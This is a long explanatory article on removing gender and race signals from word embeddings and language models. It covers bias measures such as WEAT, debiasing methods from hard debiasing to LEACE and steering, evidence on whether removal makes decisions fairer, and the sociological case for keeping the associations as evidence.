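# Removing gender and race signals from language models: fairness gains and costs to social research

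## How language models encode gender and race, and what removing them means

Word embeddings and language models turn words into lists of numbers, which computers compare to search documents, translate sentences or rank job applicants. Software learns these numbers from large collections of human writing, which links some occupations, traits and names with women or men, or with one racial group. The numbers carry the same links. Since about 2016, computer scientists have developed methods for removing these links so that products discriminate less. Over the same period, sociologists and historians have used the links as data about the societies that produced the texts.

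The gender associations that make a hiring tool defective can also be evidence for social research. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) ranked occupations in a widely used embedding of Google News articles by how strongly they leaned towards "she" rather than "he". "Nurse" came second, behind "homemaker". The hiring pipeline in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) uses a similar method, converting each CV into a list of numbers and scoring candidates by numerical closeness. With such software, a man applying for a nursing post could lose places because his CV says "John", and a woman applying for a programming post could lose places because hers says "Mary". A historian of work could use the same associations as evidence that news writing of the period associated nursing with women, and could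 check whether texts from another decade did so too. In *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation*, Nelson and Einhorn describe this split from the sociologists' side, explaining that computer scientists treated the associations as a debiasing problem while scholars of culture saw a new way to measure culture.

### From word counts to vectors

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. It is based on co-occurrence, meaning which words appear near each other. "Nurse" and "doctor" both appear near "ward" and "patient", while "carpenter" mostly does not. Co-occurrence can be pictured as a table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary, where each cell records how often two words appear close together. Words used in similar ways have similar rows. The table is enormous, so the algorithm compresses each row to a few hundred numbers while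 keeping as much of its pattern as possible.

If $M$ is the table, the algorithm looks for two much narrower tables $W$ and $C$ such that $WC^T \approx M$, and each row of $W$ is one word's embedding. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, describe what $M$ contains for the two best-known algorithms. For GloVe, it contains the logarithm of the co-occurrence count. For the main version of word2vec, it contains a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, shifted by a constant. Word2vec never builds the table explicitly, but learns by predicting neighbouring words, which amounts to the same factorisation. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, studied a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text.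 It used a ten-word window for co-occurrence and represented each of 2.2 million word forms with 300 numbers.

Because an embedding compresses all the contexts of a word, it can capture gender associations that a simple count of word pairs would misrepresent. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers tend not to mention the gender readers expect. Counting these pairs would therefore make nursing look like a man's job, but in the embedding "nurse" lies closer to "female" than to "male".

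"Closer" here usually means a higher cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(\vec u,\vec v)=\frac{\vec u\cdot\vec v}{\|\vec u\|\,\|\vec v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

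### The gender direction

The difference between two word vectors reflects how the words differ in meaning. Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives nearly the same vector as subtracting "king" from "queen". In the news embedding, this vector is also nearly the same as the one from subtracting "computer programmer" from "homemaker", an analogy Bolukbasi and colleagues used in their paper's title. Subtracting "he" from "she" therefore gives a direction along which words differ by gender.

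A single pair of words gives a noisy estimate of gender because the words can differ in other ways. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and "grandfather" has a legal sense that "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including she–he, mother–father and Mary–John, and computed the one direction that best summarises all ten differences. They call this the gender direction, and it accounts for most of the variation among the pairs.

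The projection of a word is how far its vector extends along this line. If $g$ is the gender direction, scaled to length one, the projection of a word $w$ is $\vec w\cdot g$. In an invented two-dimensional example, "she" is (0.6, 0.8), "he" is (−0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" is (0.28, 0.96). Subtracting "he" from "she" leaves (1.2, 0), so the gender direction is (1, 0) and the projection of "nurse" is 0.28. "Nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with "she" and 0.60 with "he". Replacing the 0.28 with zero makes "nurse" equally close to both. This replacement is the core of hard debiasing, the removal method that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed.

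To some extent, the projection measures something people would recognise as gender. Ten US crowd workers rated each occupation for how stereotyped it was, and their ratings correlated with the projections at 0.51. Projections from the news embedding and from a separate GloVe embedding of web pages correlated at 0.81, so the pattern does not come from one corpus or one algorithm.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

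Caliskan and colleagues used a different measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which needs no gender direction. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts such as "female" and "family". WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

The test takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (say, programmer, engineer, scientist against nurse, teacher, librarian), and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (man, male against woman, female). For any one word $w$, its association is its average similarity to the first attribute set minus its average similarity to the second:

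$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

The test statistic adds up these associations over each target set and subtracts:

$$s(X,Y,A,B)=\sum_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)$$

A positive value means that the $X$ words lean towards $A$ more than the $Y$ words do. To get a p-value, the researcher pools the target words, divides them into two equal halves in every possible way, and finds the share of divisions that yield a larger statistic than the real one. The effect size is the difference between the two sets' mean associations, divided by the standard deviation across all the target words:

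$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std\text{-}dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

The effect size in the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) cannot exceed 2. Caliskan and colleagues obtained 1.81 when they compared how strongly eight male and eight female first names were associated with career words and family words. They warn against comparing these effect sizes with those from human studies, because the test's "subjects" are words, not people. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the test systematically overestimates bias.

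### Vectors that change with context

Everything so far concerns static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. A modern language model computes a new vector for a word each time it appears, based on the surrounding text, so "nurse" has different vectors in "the nurse took his coat" and "to nurse a grievance". In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that the best single static vector for a word explains, on average, less than 5% of the variation in its vectors in three early contextual models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2.

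A chat model has no single location for "nurse", but it still has directions that represent attributes such as gender. The usual way to find a gender direction is to average the model's internal vectors over sentences about women, do the same for sentences about men, and subtract one average from the other. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) tests another way to find a gender vector on open chat and instruction models from the Qwen, Llama, Granite and Mistral families. Researchers can also add such a vector to a model's internal state while it runs, or subtract it, and see how the output changes. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses this method to check whether a model's decisions shift with gender or race.

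### Three meanings of "gender information"

People who argue about removing gender from a model often mean different things by "gender". Factual gender is part of a word's meaning, as with "king" or "sister". Stereotypical gender comes from social expectations, as with "nurse" or "pilot", and Veloso and Schütze (2026) note in *GKnow* that it can differ across times and cultures. People may also mean real statistical differences between groups, which texts reflect because their writers describe the world they live in.

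Language models need factual information about gender. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) want a model to give "he", "she" and "them" comparable probabilities after "The salesperson laughed because", but to favour "he" after "The king laughed because". A model without this information could not say who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, or choose correctly between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin" when a German translation calls for a male or a female doctor. Grammatical gender can also affect results when it is irrelevant to the task. In a test of candidate search, *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) found that gendered forms of job titles disrupted the rankings more in French, Spanish and German than in English or Dutch.

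Women make up 87.3% of US registered nurses and 18.5% of computer programmers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. Across 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the share of women in a job and how strongly an embedding associates the job's name with female terms. So a good part of what looks like stereotype in an embedding is also an accurate record of who does which job. But models can also exaggerate these differences. A model that always continues "the nurse" with "she" treats every nurse as a woman, although about one registered nurse in eight is a man. The news embedding also completed "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse", although women now make up 41.7% of the Bureau's largest category of physicians.

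Language models do not cleanly separate gender that is part of a word's definition from gender that comes from stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers to list words of each kind, then guessed each word's gender from whether it lay nearer "she" or "he" in the embedding space. The guess was right for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones, so the same comparison picks up both kinds of gender. The overlap persists in newer models. Veloso and Schütze traced the circuits (the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour) behind gendered predictions in Llama 3.1 and OLMo. In Llama, the circuit for inferring gender from stereotyped nouns such as "nurse" could by itself match the full model at inferring gender from pronouns. Somebody therefore has to decide which associations count as bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues partly acknowledge this by measuring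 bias only over words that should be gender-neutral "for the application in question".

### Race has fewer words of its own

The same separation applies to race. English has hundreds of words that are gendered by definition, such as "sister" and "king", and two pronouns that mark gender in almost every paragraph about a person. Few words carry race by definition, apart from the names of racial groups. Language models mostly encode race through signals correlated with it, above all first names and dialect.

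Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on names common among European Americans and among African Americans. The European American names were closer to pleasant words such as "love" and "peace", with an effect size of 1.41. The researchers found the same pattern with names from a field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with European American names drew 50% more interview offers. The association with pleasant words is a stereotype, since no employment statistic could account for it. The racial makeup of occupations also differs in reality. In the Bureau's 2025 data, Black workers were 12.7% of all employed people, but 28.6% of licensed practical and vocational nurses and 5.4% of software developers.

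Names still affect how some current models score résumés. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés under Black, Hispanic and White names with the same résumés under no name. Some models scored the named versions lower, and others scored them higher. One model lowered its score for all three groups on one résumé, so a score change caused by a name does not always reflect a preference between races.

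A race direction is less precise than a gender direction because race has no word pair as clean as she–he. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* derives its race direction by comparing sentences in African American Language with sentences in mainstream White English. That direction probably also captures some informality, region and class, so removing it would remove some of those too. Rare names are another difficulty. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop several African American names from their test because the names appeared too rarely in the web corpus.

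### Where removal can happen

Engineers can intervene at four points. They can change the training data, for example by deleting names and pronouns from CVs before a model learns from them. They can change the vectors or the weights, the numbers inside the model, so that a gender or race direction no longer affects what the model computes. They can train the task-specific classifier, the smaller model that turns vectors into a decision such as a hiring score, with a penalty for relying on gender. Or they can adjust the finished scores, rankings or sentences.

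Removing explicit gender markers from text helps reduce bias, but much of the gender signal remains. *ConFit v2* (2025) reports that putting gender back into the training data of an earlier version of its CV-matching system widened the gender gap in rankings by about 10%. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested how well a classifier could guess an applicant's gender from synthetic CVs, using nine different embeddings of a short biography. With names, pronouns and titles included, the classifier was right at least 96.9% of the time. Without them, it was still right 74.5% to 80.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, because word choice and phrasing revealed gender.

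The stage at which gender and race signals are removed also determines who loses that information. A company that corrects its own hiring classifier changes nothing for a sociologist who downloads the underlying embedding, but a developer who edits the vectors or weights before release changes them for every later user. The alignment training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant has a similar effect on a much larger scale.

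The field is divided over whether developers should remove gender and race signals from the models they release. Some think removal should be the default because most people encounter these models through products that can harm them. Others would keep the signals because biased associations are evidence about society that is hard to get elsewhere. A third group would decide by purpose, removing the signals from systems that make decisions about people and keeping them in systems used to study people.

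## The case for removing gender and race signals by default

The case for removing gender and race signals by default is based on the reuse of embeddings. Training a good embedding takes an enormous amount of text, so most developers download one that someone else trained. The Google News embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied has vectors for 3 million words and phrases, and anyone can build it into a product. By 2016, researchers were already using embeddings to rank documents, parse CVs and detect sentiment. A stereotype in one embedding could therefore reach many products, including ones whose developers never thought to look for it.

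"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" (2016) centers on the example of a web search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University. The department's directory listed 127 students on nearly identical pages that differed only in the students' names. A word embedding improves the search by placing "phd student" near "graduate research assistant". But it also places computing terms nearer to male names than to female ones, so if two pages differ only in the names John and Mary, it would rank John's page above Mary's. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how a product could amplify a stereotype by making women in computer science even harder to find.

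A weak association is enough to cause this, since a ranking has to put one of two otherwise equal pages on top. Bolukbasi and colleagues built this concern into their measure of bias. If $N$ is the set of words that ought to be gender-neutral and $g$ is the gender direction, then

$$\text{bias}_c=\operatorname{mean}_{w\in N}\,\lvert\cos(\vec w,g)\rvert^{c}$$

The exponent $c$ sets how strict the measure is. With $c=1$, the measure is the average size of the words' gender projections, which was 0.08 for 327 occupations in the news embedding. With $c=0$, any overlap with the gender direction, however small, counts as full bias. The paper suggests the strict setting for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight gender preference would be unacceptable.

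They also considered two reasons for leaving embeddings alone. The first is that the bias only reflects society, so people should fix society instead. They replied that computer systems are part of society, and that less biased software could help in a small way and should at least not make matters worse. The second is that the associations may be useful statistics in some applications. They accepted that the original embedding could serve in such special cases, but advised developers to "err on the side of neutrality" because of the risk of amplification. Removal by default here means that the debiased file is the standard one, and anyone who wants the gender associations has to choose the original.

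### Hard debiasing, step by step

Hard debiasing starts from the gender direction described in the previous section. It also works with several directions, which together form a gender subspace.

The next step, neutralizing, removes the gender component from every word that should not have one. If $\vec w_B$ is the part of a word's vector that lies in the gender subspace $B$, the new vector is

$$\vec w' = \frac{\vec w-\vec w_B}{\|\vec w-\vec w_B\|}$$

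The division stretches the shortened vector back to length one. For example, suppose an embedding has three numbers per word and the gender direction is $g=(1,0,0)$, so that the first number is a word's gender projection.

| Word | Original vector | Gender component removed | Rescaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| surgeon | (−0.28, 0.768, −0.576) | (0, 0.768, −0.576) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |

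Before the change, the cosine similarity of the two words is $0.6\times(-0.28)+0.64\times0.768+0.48\times(-0.576)$, or about 0.05. Afterwards it is $0.8\times0.8-0.6\times0.6=0.28$. The two jobs have a lot in common, represented here by the second number, but their opposite gender projections cancelled most of it in the original score. A search tool using the new vectors would treat a nurse's CV as somewhat relevant to a hospital's surgical department, rather than almost unrelated as it would with the old ones.

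Neutralizing requires a list of words to neutralize. Because gendered words are far fewer than neutral ones, Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gendered words and treated the rest as neutral. They picked 218 words using dictionary definitions and their own judgement, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million entries. They call the choice of words subjective and say it should ideally suit the application.

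The last step, equalizing, deals with pairs of gendered words. Even when "nurse" has no gender component, it can lie closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because those two words also differ in ways other than gender. Equalizing gives both words the same vector outside the gender subspace and places them symmetrically on either side of it. For a set of words with average $\mu$, let $\nu=\mu-\mu_B$ be the part of the average outside the subspace. For each word, let $\vec e$ be its difference from the average inside the subspace, $\vec w_B-\mu_B$, scaled to length one. The word's new vector is

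$$\vec w'=\nu+\vec e\,\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}$$

Suppose "grandmother" is (0.28, 0.768, 0.576) and "grandfather" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0) in the same invented embedding. The neutralized "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "grandmother" and 0.64 with "grandfather". Equalizing moves the pair to about (0.55, 0.784, 0.288) and (−0.55, 0.784, 0.288), which gives "nurse" a similarity of 0.80 with both. The two words still differ in gender, so the embedding can complete analogies such as "she is to grandmother as he is to grandfather".

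### The softer variant

Equalizing also removes differences that have nothing to do with stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of "to grandfather a regulation", which means to let an old rule keep applying to existing cases. A language model should assign this phrase a higher probability than "to grandmother a regulation", but it cannot do so once equalizing has made the two words interchangeable.

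They therefore offered a softer method that changes all the vectors a little and lets the developer decide how much gender to remove. It looks for one transformation $T$ of the whole embedding that minimises

$$\|(TW)^T(TW)-W^TW\|_F^2+\lambda\,\|(TN)^T(TB)\|_F^2$$

Here $W$ contains all the word vectors, $N$ the vectors of the neutral words and $B$ the gender subspace. The first term grows when the similarities between words change, and the second grows when neutral words keep a gender component. $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. A very large $\lambda$ has the same effect as neutralizing, while a small one preserves more of the original embedding. The experiments used a $\lambda$ of 0.2.

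### What the first experiments found

To test the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the embedding to generate 150 analogies to "she–he" and asked ten US crowd workers to judge each one. Most of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies from the original embedding and in 6% after hard debiasing. For example, the original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", while the debiased embedding gave "physician". The number of analogies that workers considered appropriate stayed about the same. Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes.

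On standard benchmarks, which test whether related words have similar vectors and whether the embedding can solve ordinary analogies, the scores barely moved:

| Benchmark | Original embedding | After hard debiasing | After soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (RG) | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Word similarity (WS) | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

Hard debiasing also changed some associations between gender-neutral words. In the original embedding, the occupations furthest along the direction from "football" to "softball" included "bookkeeper", "receptionist" and "registered nurse". The researchers estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved near the top of the list and "receptionist" dropped out of the top five.

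These results show that a developer could remove a good deal of visible stereotyping with almost no loss in the embedding's general quality. They are weaker evidence that the method makes products fairer. The analogy test measures differences along the she–he direction, which the method edits, so some improvement on the test was almost guaranteed. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test whether a search engine or hiring tool made fairer decisions with the new vectors.

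### Extending the method to race

A single pair of opposites cannot represent race, which has more than two categories. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, replaced the pairs with larger sets that contain a word for each group. They subtracted each set's average from its members, pooled the differences and looked for the directions along which these varied most:

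$$B=\text{the first }k\text{ components of }\;\mathrm{PCA}\left(\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\;\bigcup_{w\in D_i}(\vec w-\mu_i)\right)$$

Here $D_i$ is one of the sets, $\mu_i$ is its average, and PCA is principal component analysis, the standard way to find the main directions of variation. Once the subspace is known, neutralizing and equalizing work as they do for gender.

Embeddings trained on about 56 million sentences that US users had posted on Reddit produced analogies such as "black is to homeless as caucasian is to servicemen". The bias score is the average cosine distance between words for the groups and stereotyped words such as "violent", so a score of 1 means no similarity on average. For race, the score rose from 0.892 to 0.925 with hard debiasing and to 0.985 with soft debiasing. For gender, it rose from 0.623 to 0.700 and 0.747 respectively. The debiased embeddings remained about as useful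 for basic language tasks. With hard racial debiasing, accuracy at finding names in text rose by about half a point and accuracy at labelling parts of speech fell by about one point.

The evidence for race is weaker than for gender. The improvement from hard debiasing was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03), and the score measures how close the stereotyped words are to all the groups together, so it can't be used to tell whether they are closer to one group than to another. Manzini and colleagues also point out that a multi-group subspace has no clear ends. A word can have a large race component even when it is unclear from the method which group the word is closest to. Their word lists come from US research on stereotypes and may not fit other countries.

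### Learning which directions to remove

Both methods rely on people to choose the words that define gender or race. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier find the directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, begins by training a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the vectors. For an attribute with two values, the classifier is a single direction $w$, and it decides according to how far each vector extends along it. The method then removes that direction from every vector by multiplying with

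$$P_{N(w)}=I-\frac{ww^T}{w^Tw}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The old classifier is now useless, but a new one can often find another direction that still predicts gender. So the method trains a new classifier on the changed vectors, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear classifier does better than guessing. The complete transformation is the product of all the steps:

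$$P=P_{N(w_m)}\cdots P_{N(w_1)}P_{N(w_0)}$$

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of removing learned gender directions from a GloVe embedding. Beforehand, a linear classifier could tell the most female-leaning words from the most male-leaning ones with 100% accuracy. Afterward, accuracy was 49.3%. Removing just ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked ones, based on word pairs such as she–he, lowered it only to 80.7%. Gender is evidently present in many more directions than people would think to list.

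The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. A small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, still recovered the words' gender with 85% accuracy.

They also tested decisions, in one experiment using 393,423 short biographies from the web to predict each person's profession out of 28. They measured unfairness by the true positive rate gap. For nurses, this is the difference between the shares of female and male nurses whom the classifier correctly labels as nurses. With vectors from BERT, removal cut the average gap across professions from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

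For race, they used tweets in African American English and Standard American English and predicted whether each tweet was happy or sad. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English, removing the race signal reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.15 but lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. When both varieties were equally common in each class, removal lowered accuracy by only one point but reduced the gap only from 0.19 to 0.16. Removal therefore lowers accuracy most when race and sentiment are most closely correlated, which is also when it narrows the gap most.

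### Erasing a concept in one step

Repeated projection can remove more information than necessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and changed the vectors of other words less. Their projection removes the difference between the two groups' average vectors.

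Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain in *LEACE* why this works. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a person's group if and only if all the groups have the same average vector. A linear classifier gives each vector a score, and a group's average score is the score of its average vector. When women and men have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, and the classifier cannot use the vectors to reduce its expected error.

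Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the average squared distance between old and new:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mathbb E[X])$$

The formula first subtracts the overall average $\mathbb E[X]$. It then multiplies by $W$, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. Next, $P$ picks out the part of each rescaled vector correlated with the protected attribute. Multiplying by $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector. For an attribute with two values, this removes a single direction.

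When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase information about parts of speech from BERT, it removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection, an older method, removed 360 and still left some of the information behind. Because LEACE changes the model's representations so little, developers can apply it to every layer of a language model in turn, whereas doing this with the older method makes the output gibberish.

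LEACE's guarantee is also limited to linear classifiers, and it strictly holds only for the data used to calculate the averages. People or texts outside that sample may differ slightly.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

LEACE was still the standard linear method in late 2026. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main point of comparison. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds the condition that the transformation must not change the covariance between the vectors and the label the developer wants to predict, such as a person's profession. This condition is meant to avoid removing useful information by accident.

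Other recent work also tries to prevent nonlinear classifiers from recovering protected attributes. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, showed that a suitable classifier could still partly recover these attributes after earlier nonlinear erasure methods. Their method, Obliviator, directly reduces the statistical dependence between the vectors and the attribute, including nonlinear dependence.

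In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) removed gender with a pair of neural networks. An encoder turns each vector into a new one, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original from the new vector and the person's gender. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and any dependence between the new vector and gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder can drop it and keep everything else. On BERT vectors of the biographies, this method reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to about 56%, roughly chance, and kept accuracy at predicting professions at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy was 56% with Obliviator, or 61% when Obliviator could use the profession labels. The new method also worked on vectors from Llama and DeepSeek models, and it removed race from vectors of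 tweets.

The proof that nothing useful disappears assumes that everything else in the vectors is independent of gender. Biographies violate this assumption because women and men differ in their professions. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues suspected that no method could block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the data unless its users knew in detail how the data arose. The newer results are much better, but they do not refute that suspicion.

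Chat models have no fixed vector for a word, so they need a different approach. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes one. Karvonen and Marks computed race and gender directions from the differences between group averages. While the model ran, they set the projection on each direction to the midpoint between those averages. Setting it to zero, as hard debiasing does, damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

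### Does removal make decisions fairer?

The main objection to removal by default is that making an embedding less stereotyped does not necessarily make decisions fairer. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, found that hard debiasing made decisions less fair in one case. This result is more telling because Bolukbasi led the work on the 2016 method. They trained neural networks to predict professions from biographies, using four versions of the input. In the "scrubbed" version, they deleted explicitly gendered words. In the "strongly debiased" version, they removed the gender direction from every word, including "he" and "she".

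| Version | Accuracy at predicting professions | True positive rate gap | Accuracy at recovering gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Scrubbed text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard-debiased | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strongly debiased | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing increased the gap by about 30%, which Prost and colleagues traced to the words that the method does not change. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the original embedding their small gender components add up to noise that partly hides the person's gender. Hard debiasing sets those components to zero but keeps the gender of "she" and "Mrs". The classifier then receives a clearer signal of gender and can use it to guess the profession.

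Strong debiasing closed that channel and reduced the gap with almost no loss of accuracy, but it needed both steps. Removing the gender direction from all words without equalizing the pairs left a gap of 0.103, larger than with the original embedding. Equalizing alone reduced the gap to 0.080. But strong debiasing gives "he" and "she" the same vector, so it also erases factual gender information, which the 2016 method was designed to preserve.

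LEACE has a related problem. On the biographies, Belrose and colleagues reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose back to 0.158 when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors. A later proof by He and colleagues helps to explain this. LEACE makes women and men equal on average over the whole dataset, but the gap compares women and men within one profession. When gender and profession are linked, no transformation can achieve both kinds of equality and still let a linear classifier predict the profession.

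To see why, suppose that a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and that erasure has given male and female nurses the same average vector $n$ and male and female surgeons the same average vector $s$. The average for all women is then $0.8n+0.2s$, and for all men it is $0.2n+0.8s$. The difference is $0.6(n-s)$, which is zero only if $n=s$, in which case a linear classifier cannot tell nurses from surgeons. A developer therefore has to choose between leaving some gender information within each profession and giving up the ability to predict professions. He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each class instead. They tested it on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, not on text, though the proof applies to any kind of vector.

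Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) make a more general objection in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*. They distinguish association bias (stereotyped links between words) from empirical fairness (a system working equally well for different groups of users). Developers often assume that reducing association bias will improve empirical fairness. This assumption would hold if people used the words for their own group more often than others do, or used them differently, but often they do not.

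They illustrate this with an imaginary population of northerners, southerners, easterners and westerners. Southerners use "northern" as a term of disapproval, and northerners never use the word. A program that detects the mood of messages will learn that "northern" is negative, which is a biased association. If a developer removes that association to be fair to northerners, the program reads northerners' messages no more accurately, because they don't contain the word, and it gets more southerners' messages wrong.

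Cabello and colleagues then compared 13 language models, including several versions of BERT. They measured gender bias with three tests and fairness by whether the models' guesses at missing words matched women's guesses as often as men's. They found no consistent relationship between bias and fairness. RoBERTa-base was among the most biased models on one test but had the smallest gap between women and men on one of the two fairness measures. The comparison is fairly weak evidence because it covers few models and the three bias tests often disagreed with one another. The thought experiment is stronger because it proves that bias and unfairness need not occur together, even with perfect measurements.

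### The defenders' reply

Cabello and colleagues consider a system's users, but the case for removal is mostly about the people the system judges. Mary does not type the search query, and she loses even if the search engine works equally well for the women and men who use it. However, Cabello and colleagues cite Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who found no correlation between bias in static embeddings and how well a system resolved references to women and men in a text. So even for the people described, a better score on a bias test does not establish fairer treatment.

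Stereotyped text can also do harm even when no decision depends on it. Cabello and colleagues accept this and see reducing association bias as a way to prevent poor inferences and stereotyped writing, though not as a route to fairness. For a chat model, whose main output is text, this may be reason enough to remove gender and race signals by default.

Prost and colleagues' results are evidence against incomplete removal more than against removal itself. Hard debiasing failed because it left the clearest gender signals in place, and the stronger version improved fairness in the same experiment. A defender of removal can conclude that developers should remove more of the signal, or remove it at the point where the system makes its decision.

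The best recent evidence for this view comes from a hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks. They added names suggesting race and gender to real CVs and asked chat models which applicants to interview. In a simple test, telling the models not to discriminate kept bias low. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points despite the same instructions. The models consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Their written justifications sounded neutral, so a recruiter reading them would not have noticed the bias.

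Editing the race and gender directions brought the differences below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. The edit also worked on CVs without names that mentioned membership of a college alumni network, where the models had apparently inferred race from historically Black colleges such as Howard and Morehouse. On a broad test of knowledge, Gemma-2 and Mistral lost less than half a point, and Gemma-3 models lost between 1 and 3.7 points. The experiment supports removal more directly than the analogy tests of 2016 because it measured decisions. It also shows that removal need not favour a particular group, since here it took away an advantage that women and Black applicants had.

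Developers of erasure methods do not claim that removal is enough to ensure fairness. Ravfogel and colleagues leave checking to the user, and Simai and colleagues write that concept erasure "is not a fairness guarantee". The case for removing the signals by default is that users often do not check. An applicant ranked a few places lower because of bias will rarely find out, and the developer who downloaded the embedding may never look. A sociologist who needs the gender associations knows this in advance and can ask for the unedited file, if the embedding's developer has published one.

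## The case for keeping them: biased associations as evidence about society

Sociologists and historians who use embeddings as evidence want to measure the associations that engineers want to remove. The sociologists Nelson and Einhorn call algorithmic bias a "sociological resource". They reason that language carries a society's shared assumptions, such as which jobs suit women and who deserves respect. When researchers found in the 2010s that word2vec placed "nurse" near "she" and "philosopher" near "he", sociologists concluded that a computer could recover those assumptions from more text than anyone could read. Nelson and Einhorn agree that the same associations would do harm in software that sorts job applications. They also set a condition called algorithmic fidelity, which requires relationships in the model to match those in the social world. Researchers therefore need to check each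 measure against something outside the text.

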